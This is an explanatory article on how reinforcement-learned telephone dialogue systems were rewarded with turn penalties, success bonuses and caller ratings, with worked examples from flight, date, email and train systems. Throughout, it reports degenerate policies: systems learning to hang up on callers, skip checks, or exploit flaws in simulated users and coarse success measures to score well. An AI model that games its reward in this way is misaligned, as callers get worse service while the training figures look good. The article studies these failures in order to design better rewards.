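# Turn penalties, success bonuses and degenerate policies in task-oriented dialogue systems

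## How a dialogue policy is trained on a turn penalty and a success bonus

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as booking a flight, finding a restaurant or reaching the right extension at a company. Many early systems answered telephones in call centres, where they saved the cost of a human operator. Their designers wrote the conversation by hand as a flow chart that set which question came first, when to repeat it and when to check what the caller had said. From the late 1990s, researchers began to replace the flow chart with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. The designer still chooses the reward, usually a small penalty for every turn and a large bonus for success. Some systems trained on such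 rewards hung up on callers early or checked facts that didn't need checking.

### The parts of a spoken system

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual chain of components in a spoken dialogue system. A speech recogniser turns sound into words, and a second component turns the words into a dialogue act, a label for what the speaker is doing, such as giving a destination or saying no. The system then updates its state, the record of where the dialogue stands. A rule called the policy picks the system's next dialogue act from that state, and further components turn that act into speech.

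Most of the state concerns slots, the pieces of information the system must obtain before it can do the job. A train-booking system might have one slot for the destination and one for the day. Tracking every possible value of every slot makes the number of states unmanageable, so designers commonly record only whether each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, according to *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006).

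A dialogue system can't be sure what the user wants, because speech recognisers make mistakes. Young and colleagues put the error rate at 15 to 30% of words in public places and cars. A system can allow for this by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each thing the user might want, and updating it after every utterance. Researchers call a dialogue modelled with such hidden facts a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and one in which the system treats its state as certain a Markov decision process (MDP). The system can also check with the user that they share the same understanding, which is called grounding. Schatzmann and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. An explicit confirmation takes a whole turn: "Your destination is New York, is that correct?" An implicit confirmation is part of the next question, as when the system asks for the date of the trip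 to New York. The implicit form is quicker, but a mistake that goes unnoticed can take a long time to repair.

### Learning from a score

An annotator can mark a recorded dialogue as a success or a failure, but nobody can say which action in each state would have been best in the long run. Training a policy on examples of good conversations would require the second kind of judgement, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the first. It aims to maximise the average return, which is the sum of all rewards in one dialogue, with later rewards counting for less. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, pointed out that discounting favours short dialogues even without a turn penalty, and that it can represent callers hanging up, since a γ of 0.99 amounts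 to a 1% risk at every turn that the conversation ends.

One of the simplest algorithms, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated return Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every turn it nudges the estimate towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the update. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one, because an action it never tries keeps its initial estimate.

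One method that Young and colleagues review needed around 100,000 dialogues to train a policy. That is too many to collect from real callers, so researchers built user simulators, which are programs that play the caller. A typical simulator draws a random goal, keeps a list of things it still has to say or find out, and uses them to answer the system's dialogue acts. An error model then garbles some of the answers to imitate speech recognition errors. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) compares learning methods at error rates of 0, 15 and 30%, with a new set of user characteristics drawn for every dialogue.

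### The customary reward

In 2006, Paek described the typical practice as giving a small negative reward for each turn and a large positive or negative one when the interaction ends in success or failure. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found the same hand-set scheme in most of the work they surveyed. With a success bonus B, a failure penalty F and a turn penalty c, a dialogue of T turns has an undiscounted return of B − cT if it succeeds and −F − cT if it fails.

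There is some evidence for scoring success and dialogue length. Young and colleagues report that when researchers fitted users' satisfaction ratings to measurable features of the dialogues, these two were typically the most important predictors. There is much less evidence for any particular set of weights. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, wrote that designers set the weights "in a fairly ad hoc manner". Paek made the same complaint and warned that a system's behaviour is very sensitive to the weights.

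In an invented example of this scheme, B = 20, F = 0 and c = 1, and a caller wants a train ticket to Leeds on Tuesday. The system asks for the destination, and the recogniser correctly identifies "Leeds" but with low confidence, so the system asks the caller to confirm it, and the caller says yes. The system then asks for the day, and the recogniser mistakes "Tuesday" for "Thursday". The system asks the caller to confirm that too, the caller corrects it, and the system books the ticket and ends the dialogue.

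| Turn | System's act | State afterwards | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request destination | Destination known, day unknown | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Confirm destination | Destination confirmed, day unknown | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | Request day | Destination confirmed, day known (wrongly) | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | Confirm day | Both confirmed, day corrected | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | Book and close | Task completed | −1 + 20 | 15 |

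The check on Leeds turned out to be unnecessary, and without it the system would have earned 16. Skipping the check on the day would also have saved a point, but it would have put the caller on Thursday's train, for a return of −4 after four turns and no bonus. It isn't possible to tell beforehand which check will matter, because the policy has only some indication of how likely each slot is to be wrong. Much of what it learns in training is how doubtful a slot has to be before a check is worth the turn penalty.

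### What one more turn has to earn

That price can be worked out. Let p be the chance that the dialogue succeeds if the system finishes now. The expected final payment is pB − (1 − p)F, which is the same as p(B + F) − F. Suppose that one more turn raises the chance of success by Δ. The expected payment goes up by Δ(B + F) and the turn costs c, so the turn is worth taking only if

Δ > c/(B + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even gain. With a success bonus of 20, no failure penalty and a turn penalty of 1, which researchers have used for searches of restaurants and other databases, it is 1/20, or 5 percentage points. It is also 5 points with a bonus of 10, a failure penalty of 10 and a turn penalty of 1, the setting in a ticket-booking simulation. With a bonus of 40 and the same penalties, used in work on booking movie tickets, it is 1/50, or 2 points.

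The first two settings give a turn the same weight relative to success, because only the sum of B and F enters the formula. Switching from 20/0/1 to 10/10/1 subtracts 10 points from the final reward of every dialogue, whatever the policy did. A designer who wants a more careful system can therefore raise either the bonus or the failure penalty, and without discounting, the effect is the same.

Suppose that success depends on a slot whose value is 97% likely to be right. Even a confirmation that always catches and repairs a mistake within the turn can add only 3 percentage points to the chance of success. The best policy skips that confirmation under 20/0/1 and makes it under 40/10/1. If the value is only 90% likely to be right, the best policy confirms it under all three settings. In this simple model, the larger bonus therefore changes confirmation only for slots whose values are between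 95 and 98% likely to be right.

Designers have also used values very different from these. In 2005, Paek and a colleague, Chickering, trained a speech-controlled web browser. According to Frampton and Lemon, the system earned 100 points for executing the right command, lost 100 for executing the wrong one, and lost 75 for each request to confirm or repeat. A single confirmation therefore had to raise the chance of executing the right command by at least 37.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, and very few would do so.

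Some turns gain nothing by themselves. Asking for the day, for example, is useless until the system books the ticket. For these turns, the comparison has to cover the whole run, so three turns must together add three times the break-even gain. Discounting also raises the break-even gain slightly, because every extra turn postpones the bonus. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Casanueva and colleagues used, and a chance of success that is already 80%, the break-even gain under 20/0/1 rises from 5 points to about 5.9.

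### When giving up scores better

A system can also end the dialogue without having done the job. If quitting counts as failure, quitting now returns −F from here on. Going on for an expected n more turns, with a chance p of success at the end, returns p(B + F) − F − nc. The two F terms cancel, and going on pays only when

p > nc/(B + F).

With eight turns left, continuing is worth more than giving up if the chance of success exceeds 40% under 20/0/1 or 10/10/1, or 16% under 40/10/1. Eight turns is an ordinary dialogue length. The scores that Casanueva and colleagues report for a hand-written policy searching Cambridge restaurants imply about six turns per dialogue with no recognition errors and between eight and nine at an error rate of 30%. That policy succeeded in about 90% of the noisy dialogues, so a competent system begins a call with a chance of success well above these thresholds.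 Giving up can become the better choice when a call has gone badly, or when the system is too untrained to finish most of its calls.

The rule is slightly too pessimistic because it compares quitting now only with continuing to the end, and a policy can also continue for one turn and then decide. Suppose a call under 20/0/1 has a 30% chance of success and eight turns left. Continuing to the end returns 6 − 8 = −2 on average, which is worse than the 0 from quitting. But suppose the next turn will show for certain whether the call can succeed. The system loses 1 point for that turn, then quits if the call can't succeed. In the 30% of cases where it can, the system takes seven more turns and earns 20. The average return is 0.3 × 13 − 1 = 2.9, so the system should continue.

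The threshold also depends on whether the designer counts an abandoned call as a failure. If quitting escapes the failure penalty, the F terms no longer cancel and the threshold becomes (nc + F)/(B + F). With B = 10, F = 10, c = 1 and eight turns left, continuing would have the higher expected reward only if the chance of success were above 90%, so a penalty meant to discourage wrong bookings would encourage the policy to hang up.

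### Four faults and their possible causes

Four kinds of unwanted behaviour recur in systems trained this way. In a premature hang-up, the system ends a call that could still have succeeded. In over-confirmation, it checks facts that are already near certain. In skipped grounding, it acts on a slot value without confirming it, even though the value may well have been misrecognised. In a rushed offer or closing, it proposes something or says goodbye before it has learned what the user needs.

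All four policies are degenerate because no designer would want them, although they score well under their reward, or at least better than what the learner has tried so far. The same behaviour can have different causes. It may be the best policy under the stated reward, or learning may have stopped there although better policies existed. It may also have scored well because the success measure or the simulated user did not reflect the harm it would have done to real callers.

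| Fault | Best under the stated reward | Learning stopped there | Harm not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature hang-up | Chance of success is below nc/(B + F) | Successes are rare early on, and the quickest failure costs least | Quitting escapes the failure penalty |
| Over-confirmation | Turns are so cheap that tiny gains pay | An early success came with many checks, and the learner seldom tried fewer | Simulated users never lose patience |
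| Skipped grounding | The check adds less than c/(B + F) | Early dialogues with checks happened to fail | Nobody compares the booking with the user's goal, or simulated speech is too clean |
| Rushed offer or closing | Another question costs more than it adds | Early offers sometimes worked before the learner had found a good order of questions | Any offer counts as success, or simulated users have simple needs |

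Changing the weights of the turn penalty and success bonus can fix bad behavior that is optimal under the old weights. It may do little if the learner is stuck on a suboptimal policy, and it may not reliably help if the simulator doesn't model the harm that the behavior causes.

It is sometimes easy to tell that a learner is stuck rather than optimal, because finding one better policy is enough to show it. Casanueva and colleagues scored every dialogue as 20 for success minus its length. In one task, the system helped users choose a laptop, with no recognition errors and no hand-written limits on its choice of action. After 4,000 training dialogues, the learning method A2C succeeded 26.8% of the time and had an average score of −5.0, while a hand-written policy succeeded 97% of the time and averaged 11.7. The learned policy was therefore far from the best available.

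The numbers also show how a learner can come to hang up on every caller. The available actions included saying goodbye, and a policy that did so on the first turn of every call would have scored about −1. For the A2C learner this would have been an improvement of four points, even though a policy almost 17 points better existed. The learner would then have had trouble abandoning that policy. By the end of those 4,000 dialogues, the learners that explored by random choice were choosing randomly on about 5% of turns, and a system that otherwise hangs up at once would hardly ever make, by chance, the several right moves in a row that lead to a sale.

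Paek objected that designers seldom tune hand-written policies to the reward used to compare them with learned ones, so a learned policy that beats a hand-written one may still be poor.

Faults that don't lower the score are the hardest to find, because the training figures look good. Young and colleagues warn that policy training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator", so a policy can do very well in simulation and poorly in the field. If a simulated caller answers the same question ten times without complaint, the policy loses only the turn penalty each time it repeats the question. Some designers did build in impatience. Frampton and Lemon describe a 2002 simulator by Pietquin and Renals whose users grew more likely to hang up each time they had to repeat a slot. But Pietquin and Renals set those probabilities by intuition, as other designers set the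 reward.

The success measure can also be too coarse. Paek noted that misunderstanding a caller can do more damage than failing to accept what the caller said, but a single failure penalty treats both the same. He also doubted that one fixed turn penalty suits everyone, since a person comparing holiday prices may welcome a longer conversation that would annoy somebody who just wants a ticket.

Paek called it "essentially cheating" to test a policy on the simulator it was trained on. He cited work in which policies trained on a poor simulator did well on that simulator but failed on a better one, while policies trained on the better simulator did well on both. Young and colleagues recommend training on one simulator and testing on another. This can expose some of these faults before a real caller encounters them, but only if the second simulator responds to harm that the first one did not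 respond to.

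## A flight-information system that first learned to hang up

Levin and Pieraccini proposed in 1997 that a system could learn its dialogue policy by reinforcement learning. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) developed the idea at AT&T in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*. One of their tasks is a small example on paper, in which a system asks a caller for a date, and the other is a simulated flight-information service. In both, the system can learn to close the conversation before asking anything. This can be the best policy in the date example, but the flight system did it only early in training.

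### Filling in a date

The date system has two slots, the day and the month. It can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for both in one open question, or close the dialogue and submit the form as it stands. Barzilay (2004), in the lecture *Dialogue Systems*, counted 411 states: a start state with both slots empty, 31 states with only a day, 12 with only a month, 366 with a full date, and an end state.

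Levin and colleagues gave the learner a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. The cost of a dialogue is

C = Wi × (interactions) + We × (errors) + Wf × (empty slots).

Wi is the penalty for each interaction, including the one that closes the dialogue. We is the penalty for each wrong value on the submitted form, and Wf is the penalty for each slot left blank. There is no success bonus, so a correct form only avoids the penalties for errors and blanks.

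A system that closes at once has one interaction and leaves two slots empty, so its cost is Wi + 2Wf. If it asks the open question and then closes, it has two interactions. The recogniser gets each value wrong with probability p2, so there are 2p2 errors on average and the expected cost is 2Wi + 2p2We. If the system asks for the day and the month separately, it has three interactions and an error probability of p1 for each value, so the expected cost is 3Wi + 2p1We. Normally p1 is lower than p2, because the recogniser has fewer words to distinguish when the answer can only be a month.

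Comparing these costs in pairs shows when each policy wins:

- Closing at once is cheaper than the open question if p2 > (Wf − Wi/2)/We.
- Closing at once is cheaper than two direct questions if p1 > (Wf − Wi)/We.
- Two direct questions are cheaper than the open question if p2 − p1 > Wi/(2We).

Asking a direct question is also worthwhile only if it reduces the other penalties by more than the turn penalty. Asking for the month replaces a guaranteed penalty of Wf for a blank with an average penalty of p1We for a possible error, so Wf − p1We must exceed the turn penalty.

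With Wi = 1, We = 5 and Wf = 3, consider a very poor recogniser that makes errors on 60% of answers to the open question and 45% of answers to direct ones. Each direct question then saves 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 but adds a turn penalty of 1, so the system does better not to ask. The total penalty is 7 for closing at once, 7.5 for asking two direct questions and 8 for asking the open question. The table compares this case with three others.

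| Weights and error rates | Close at once | One open question | Two direct questions | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wf = 3, p2 = 0.6, p1 = 0.45 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | Close at once |
| Wf = 5, p2 = 0.6, p1 = 0.45 | 11 | 8 | 7.5 | Two direct questions |
| Wf = 3, p2 = 0.3, p1 = 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | Two direct questions |
| Wf = 3, p2 = 0.2, p1 = 0.15 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 | One open question |

A learner can reach the same answer without listing whole policies. Barzilay gives the standard equation for the lowest expected cost V*(s) from a state s:

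V*(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now, and the sum averages the lowest expected costs of the states s′ to which the action may lead. Suppose the system in the first row of the table already has a day. Closing now costs 1 for the interaction and 3 for the empty month, a total of 4. Asking for the month and then closing costs 2 for the interactions and 2.25 for the possible error, a total of 4.25, so the system should close. One step earlier, asking for the day costs 1 for the question, 2.25 for the possible error and the 4 just calculated. The total is 7.25, which is more than the 7 it costs to close without asking anything.

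Hanging up is therefore the optimal policy under these weights, and more training would only reinforce that policy. A small change to the weights is enough to alter it. Raising Wf above 3.25, an increase of just over 8%, switches the best policy from asking nothing to asking both questions. Lowering Wi below 0.75 or We below about 4.4 has the same effect. Asking one direct question and then closing is never the only best policy, because each question adds the same amount to the total penalty and removes the same amount from it. A designer who raised Wf gradually would therefore see no change in behaviour until the system abruptly began asking both questions.

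The longer dialogue is not clearly better for the caller. If errors in the two slots are independent, two direct questions produce a fully correct date in only about 30% of calls. Raising Wf to 5 makes the system ask for the date, but about 70% of the forms it submits will still contain a mistake. Lowering We has the same effect on behaviour by reducing the penalty for wrong dates. With a recogniser this poor, a designer might reasonably prefer an empty form to a wrong one, and would probably want to transfer the caller to a human operator.

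The example also lacks any way to check what the caller said. Suppose the system could use one more interaction to read the date back, and this corrected a share r of the errors. With the original weights, asking both questions and then checking would cost 4 + 4.5(1 − r), which is less than 7 if the check corrects more than a third of the errors. Closing at once is therefore optimal only among the actions the designer provided. Adding a moderately reliable confirmation would stop the system from hanging up without any change to the weights, and would also make the forms more accurate.

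### The flight task

The second task came from the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), a research domain in which people ask a database about flights. According to Frampton and Lemon, the system could greet the user with an open question, ask for a particular detail such as the origin or airline, retrieve matching flights, present them, ask the user to relax a requirement, or end the dialogue. The system's state recorded which details it had, how many flights it had retrieved and whether it had presented any.

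The cost again began with a turn penalty, and three other terms replaced the charges for errors and empty slots:

C = WiNi + WrNr + Wo fo(No) + WsFs

Ni is the length of the dialogue, Nr is the number of records retrieved from the database, and No is the number presented to the user. The function fo is zero for a reasonable number of flights and rises rapidly above that number. That number depends on the medium, since a user can remember only a few flights read aloud but can look through a longer list on a screen. The last term, Fs, measures whether the dialogue succeeded.

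The system trained with a simulated user that communicated in dialogue acts instead of speech. A random model determined how many details the user volunteered after the greeting, which ones, and whether the user answered the question asked, added other details or agreed to relax a requirement. A fixed part of the program kept the user's wishes consistent, so that a user who wanted to fly to Pittsburgh didn't ask for Philadelphia a few turns later.

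Recorded ATIS dialogues could supply only some of these probabilities. The system never took the initiative in the recordings, so they contained no replies to questions about a missing detail or to suggestions that the user relax a requirement. Levin and colleagues set the probabilities for those replies by intuition. These estimates matter because the system was supposed to learn when such questions were worth an extra turn, which depends partly on how often users reply helpfully.

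The learner used a Monte Carlo method, which updates its estimates only after a dialogue ends. For each action it took, it added up the costs from that point to the end and averaged the total with the totals from earlier dialogues in which it had taken the same action in the same state. It then increasingly chose the actions with the lowest averages.

### From closing at once to finding flights

Within a few dialogues, the system learned to end the conversation immediately. An untrained system chooses its actions more or less at random, which can easily incur a larger total penalty than hanging up.

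Some invented weights show why. Suppose the system is penalized 1 for each turn, 0.01 for each retrieved record, 1 for each flight presented beyond the fifth, and 20 for ending a dialogue without showing any flights. Closing at once gives a total penalty of 21. An untrained system might ask for the airline, retrieve 1,000 flights, ask the user to accept other airlines and then close without showing any. Its penalty would be 4 for the turns, 10 for the records and 20 for the failure, a total of 34. If it read out 50 of the flights instead of asking about other airlines, it would avoid the failure penalty, but the total would rise to 59.

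A competent dialogue, in which the system greets the user, asks two questions, retrieves four flights, presents them and closes, would have a far lower total cost of just over 6. But the system has to choose several suitable actions in the right order, and an untrained system seldom does. The cost that the learner first associates with greeting therefore includes the random behaviour that usually follows. Closing always ends the dialogue at a cost of 21, so its estimate is accurate after a single trial. The estimate for greeting becomes favourable only once the system has learned what to do next.

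This also explains how the system could stop hanging up. As long as it kept trying other actions, it could learn that presenting a short list incurred little penalty, then that retrieving a short list was a good way to reach that point, and eventually that greeting the user was a good way to start. The task was small enough for this kind of search, since the system explored only 111 states in all of training.

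The final policy always began with the greeting. If the user's reply left out the origin, the destination or the airline, the system asked for whatever was missing and then searched the database. If no flights matched, it asked the user to relax the requirement on the airline or the departure time and searched again. If too many matched, it asked for another detail, such as the departure time. Once it had a reasonable number of flights, it presented them and closed the dialogue.

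Frampton and Lemon noticed that this policy was inefficient because it kept asking for all three details even when those it already had matched one flight or none. However, the state included the number of matches only after a search, and each record retrieved added to the penalty. Searching early would sometimes have saved a question, but at other times it would have added a penalty for hundreds of flights that the system could not present. Whether asking first was better depends on the weights and on how many flights typically matched.

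A developer who stopped training after a few dialogues would have seen the flight system hang up without greeting the user or asking anything, exactly like the date system in the first row of the table. The developer could tell the two cases apart by scoring a complete, hand-written dialogue with the same cost function. In the date example, asking both questions has a cost of 7.5 and hanging up has a cost of 7, so the designer has to change the weights, the recogniser or the available actions. In the flight task, a better policy already existed under the same weights, so the developer only needed to keep training.

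The simulator had no recognition errors, which made hanging up less attractive than it might be on a real telephone line. Those errors are the only reason to hang up in the date example. With p1 and p2 both at zero, the open question gives a total penalty of 2, while closing at once still gives 7. Even with recognition errors, a full dialogue in the flight task would be the better choice under the invented weights if it had more than about a 25% chance of counting as a success. But errors could have made good dialogues rarer and harder to identify during training, so the system might have taken longer to stop hanging up.

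### Any flight counted as a success

The success term was binary and switched to success as soon as the system presented any data. Levin and colleagues assumed that this data matched the request, which was reasonable in the simulation because the system always received the user's details correctly.

Suppose a recogniser on a real telephone line gets each of the three details right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It gets all three right in about 73% of calls. In the other 27%, the system searches for the wrong thing, perhaps flights to Austin for a caller who said Boston. As long as it finds some flights and reads them out, the success term counts the call as a success. Adding recognition errors to the simulator would not teach a learner using this measure to check what it had heard, because checking would use up turns without improving the score.

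Whether the user got the right flight therefore had little influence on the policy's questions. The system narrowed the search because retrieving and presenting long lists carried high penalties. If the user's reply to the greeting matched only two flights, the system could have presented them at once and earned full credit, even if the user had a preferred airline that it had not asked about. The success measure also gave the same credit for a flight that met every requirement as for one the user accepted only after giving up the preferred airline.

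Other researchers soon added recognition errors. *Fast Reinforcement Learning of Dialog Strategies* (2000) extended the AT&T work by testing whether a system could learn optimal policies despite these errors, and by reducing the training data needed. In *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, Pietquin and Renals (2002) simulated a recogniser for a system that helped users choose among 350 computers. The recogniser made errors at different rates for different kinds of answer, such as numbers and names, and gave each answer a confidence level between 0 and 1. The simulated user had a goal, could express dissatisfaction if the system failed to meet it, and could end the dialogue after a fixed number of turns.

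Pietquin and Renals also gave the system an action for confirming a detail, and they let it use only high-confidence details in a database search. The system therefore couldn't search with a doubtful value, however small the penalty for doing so might have been. This rule prevented some of the behavior that the cost function had allowed in the flight task.

The learned policy was broadly similar to the one expected without recognition errors. It greeted the user, asked questions, searched, and then relaxed or added requirements as needed. The main difference was the order of the questions. Four details were generally enough to find a suitable computer, and without the simulated recogniser the system would have been equally likely to ask for any of them. With it, the system first asked for details that were easier to recognise, such as memory size before brand. This raised its confidence in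 the answers and avoided unnecessary confirmations.

With some weights, Pietquin and Renals's cost function could reward long conversations. It subtracted a credit for the recogniser's confidence on every turn, so the net cost of an ordinary question was Wt − Wcl × CL, where Wt is the turn penalty, CL is the confidence level and Wcl is its weight. If the turn penalty were 1 and the confidence weight 2, a question answered with a confidence of 0.9 would lower the total cost by 0.8. The best policy might then be to keep asking easy questions until the user hung up. Pietquin and Renals reported that their system kept dialogues short, so they evidently avoided such weights, but a designer trying to encourage accurate recognition could easily choose them by mistake.

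### Common sense from a simple cost

Levin and colleagues concluded from the flight experiment that a simple objective could produce a fairly complex policy, similar to those that several research groups had designed by hand. The final policy supports this. Without being told to, the system learned to ask for a departure time when it had found too many flights, because presenting a long list carried a larger penalty than asking another question. It learned to suggest other airlines after an empty search because success required presenting some flights, and it closed promptly after presenting them because further turns would have added to the penalty.

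This is evidence that suitable weights exist, but weaker evidence that a designer could find them without already knowing what the finished system should do. The researchers had a good idea of sensible behaviour from the hand-designed policies, and could have rejected any weights that produced something else. A designer working on a new task may have no such policies for comparison, and the date example shows that behaviour can change abruptly when a weight moves by a few per cent.

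The experiment did not test the sensitivity of the flight policy. Frampton and Lemon pointed out that Levin and colleagues learned only one policy and didn't report its average score or compare it with a hand-written or random one. They tested it only on the simulated user that had trained it. It would have been especially useful to know the cost of one of the hand-designed policies. If it had been lower than the learned policy's cost, that would have shown that training stopped too early. If it had been higher, someone could have asked whether callers preferred the learned policy, or whether the cost function left out something the designers had considered.

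Later researchers tried to derive the weights from callers' satisfaction ratings. Paek doubted that most application developers could choose the weights well, since a developer who accepted the defaults might later be puzzled by what the system did. To correct one odd action several turns into a dialogue, the developer might have to change the rewards, the states or the discount factor, and any of these changes could alter the system's behaviour elsewhere. In a hand-written policy, the developer could just change the rule for that action. Paek thought some developers would do better to write rules they understood than to adjust rewards.

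Paek also suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who already performs the task well. In a flight-information service, this would mean watching human operators and working out which weights would make their choices optimal. But many different weights may explain the same choices. An operator who hears almost every caller correctly will ask for the date whether Wf is 3 or 5, so watching that operator would not help in choosing between the two values for a system with a much worse recogniser.

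## Telephone systems rewarded by real callers' results and ratings

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert had left designers to choose the weights. Other researchers at AT&T tried to get the reward from callers instead, either by asking how satisfied they were or by checking whether the system had found what they wanted. In the main experiments, nobody set a turn penalty by hand.

### Fitting weights to satisfaction ratings

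In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems that gave Italian train times. One used explicit confirmations and the other used implicit ones. The explicit system succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether the extra success was worth the extra length. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to settle such questions with callers' ratings:

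1. Choose some tasks and list the details that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and time.
2. Ask people to carry out the tasks with versions of the system that behave differently.
3. Have each person fill in a survey after the call, and turn the answers into a satisfaction score.
4. Measure how well the call succeeded, and record its costs, such as its length and the number of utterances spent on repairing mistakes.
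5. Use linear regression to find the weights on success and costs that best predict satisfaction.

The result is an equation of the form

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

Here κ measures success, the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are the fitted weights. N puts all the measures on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. κ is the share of details that the caller and system got right, corrected for lucky guesses. If they get 79.5% right and would have got 7.9% right by chance, κ is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or about 0.78.

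Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, half of whom used each train system. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to success and −0.78 to repairs, and the implicit system scored higher overall although it succeeded less often. The total number of utterances dropped out of the equation because calls with many repairs were nearly always long, so length added little to the prediction once repairs were included. Callers may still have cared about length, but a policy trained on this equation would lose no reward by adding a turn that wasn't a repair.

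Once the weights are known, the equation can score new calls without a survey, and a learner can use that score as the reward at the end of each call. Researchers returned to this idea in 2020 and 2021 with learned estimators of satisfaction.

### An email reader with no charge for length

*Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998) used the method to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) then trained and tested a complete policy. For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in total. In each call they had to find information, such as the time and place of a meeting, in two messages.

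ELVIS chose at random among several ways of doing three things:

- **Taking the initiative.** ELVIS could ask for one piece of information at a time and tell callers what they could say (system initiative), or let them begin with a full request such as "Read me my messages from Kim" (mixed initiative).
- **Summarising a folder.** It could list senders or subjects, list both, or ask the caller which to use.
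- **Handling several matching messages.** It could list them and start reading the first, only list them, or list them and explain how to choose one.

After each call, the survey gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The fitted equation was

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections.

Completion records whether callers thought they had finished the task, and recognition measures how much of their speech the system understood. The last two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted the system and at which the system replied that it hadn't understood. Recognition had twice the weight of completion. The equation explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction and did about as well on calls not used to fit it.

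The equation did not include dialogue length. Walker had recorded the number of turns and the elapsed time but doubted that these measures would carry over to other tasks, because a difficult task takes longer with any system.

The learned policy was to use system initiative, read the first message, and give a full summary at the start of a call and a shorter one later. Walker used the shorter summary throughout the test because the full one had only a slight advantage, and choosing between them required tracking the caller's progress through the assigned tasks, which a system in ordinary use couldn't do.

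Six new callers then made 18 test calls. Average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training, and the share of calls that callers considered complete rose from 85% to 94%. The average number of system turns also rose, from 23.1 to 29.2, and the average duration from about 312 to 369 seconds. Satisfaction therefore rose even though the calls were longer, but there were only six callers and the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The comparison was with random choices, so it doesn't show that the learned policy was better than one a good designer would have written.

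The training calls suggest how a customary reward might have changed the result. Calls with system initiative averaged 24.2 system turns and 87% completion, against 21.2 turns and 80% with mixed initiative. With a success bonus of 20, no failure penalty and a turn penalty of 1, the three extra turns would have to raise completion by 15 percentage points to offset their penalty. They came with only 7 points more, so mixed initiative would have scored better. With a bonus of 40, a failure penalty of 10 and the same turn penalty, they would have to raise completion by only 6 points, so system initiative would have scored better. Callers rated system initiative higher, at 28.9 against 25.0.

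Walker, Fromer and Narayanan compared system initiative with mixed initiative in 108 calls. System-initiative calls were longer and had a slightly lower κ (0.81 against 0.83), so a reward combining κ with a turn penalty would have ranked mixed initiative higher whatever the weights. Callers still preferred system initiative, perhaps because it recognized their speech much better. Its recognition score was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for mixed initiative.

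### Using survey answers directly

A designer can also use the survey answers directly as the reward, without the regression. Singh, Kearns and colleagues (1999) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, with recorded calls to ELVIS and to TOOT, a train-timetable system. A TOOT call earned 1 if the caller said they would use the system again, 0 if they said "maybe", and −1 if they said no.

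In 146 TOOT calls, the estimated value of a dialogue fell as it grew longer. In 227 ELVIS calls, however, there was a best length at each stage of the task, and both shorter and longer dialogues were worth less. A fixed turn penalty can't represent that preference, because it always favours the shorter of two equally successful calls.

Even the TOOT result may not justify a turn penalty. The recogniser had usually made several errors in the longest calls, so callers may have disliked the errors more than the length. A penalty on every turn would also discourage confirmations, which seemed valuable. The estimated value of a TOOT dialogue rose steadily with the number of details the caller had confirmed, but hardly depended on how many unconfirmed details the system had collected. These are correlations in recorded calls, and Singh, Kearns and colleagues presented their software mainly as a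 tool for finding such patterns.

### NJFun and confirmation without a turn penalty

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on callers' results rather than their opinions of the call. Their system, NJFun, helped people find things to do in New Jersey. A training call earned 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time of day in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. There was no turn penalty or discounting, so any confirmation that improved the chance of success was worth making.

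NJFun's design kept calls short anyway, because the system could ask for each detail at most twice before it had to move on. Singh and colleagues also made the obvious decisions by hand and let the system learn only the difficult ones. In particular, they didn't let it say goodbye at the start of a call, which the system in Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's simulation could do, so it couldn't learn to hang up at once, whatever the reward.

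That left 42 states in which NJFun had two options. In some it chose between a more open and a more restrictive question, and in others whether to confirm a detail. This gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The researchers collected 311 training calls from 54 AT&T employees, with the system choosing at random, and used them to build a model of where each action tended to lead. They then computed the best policy for that model and tested it in 124 calls from 21 other employees.

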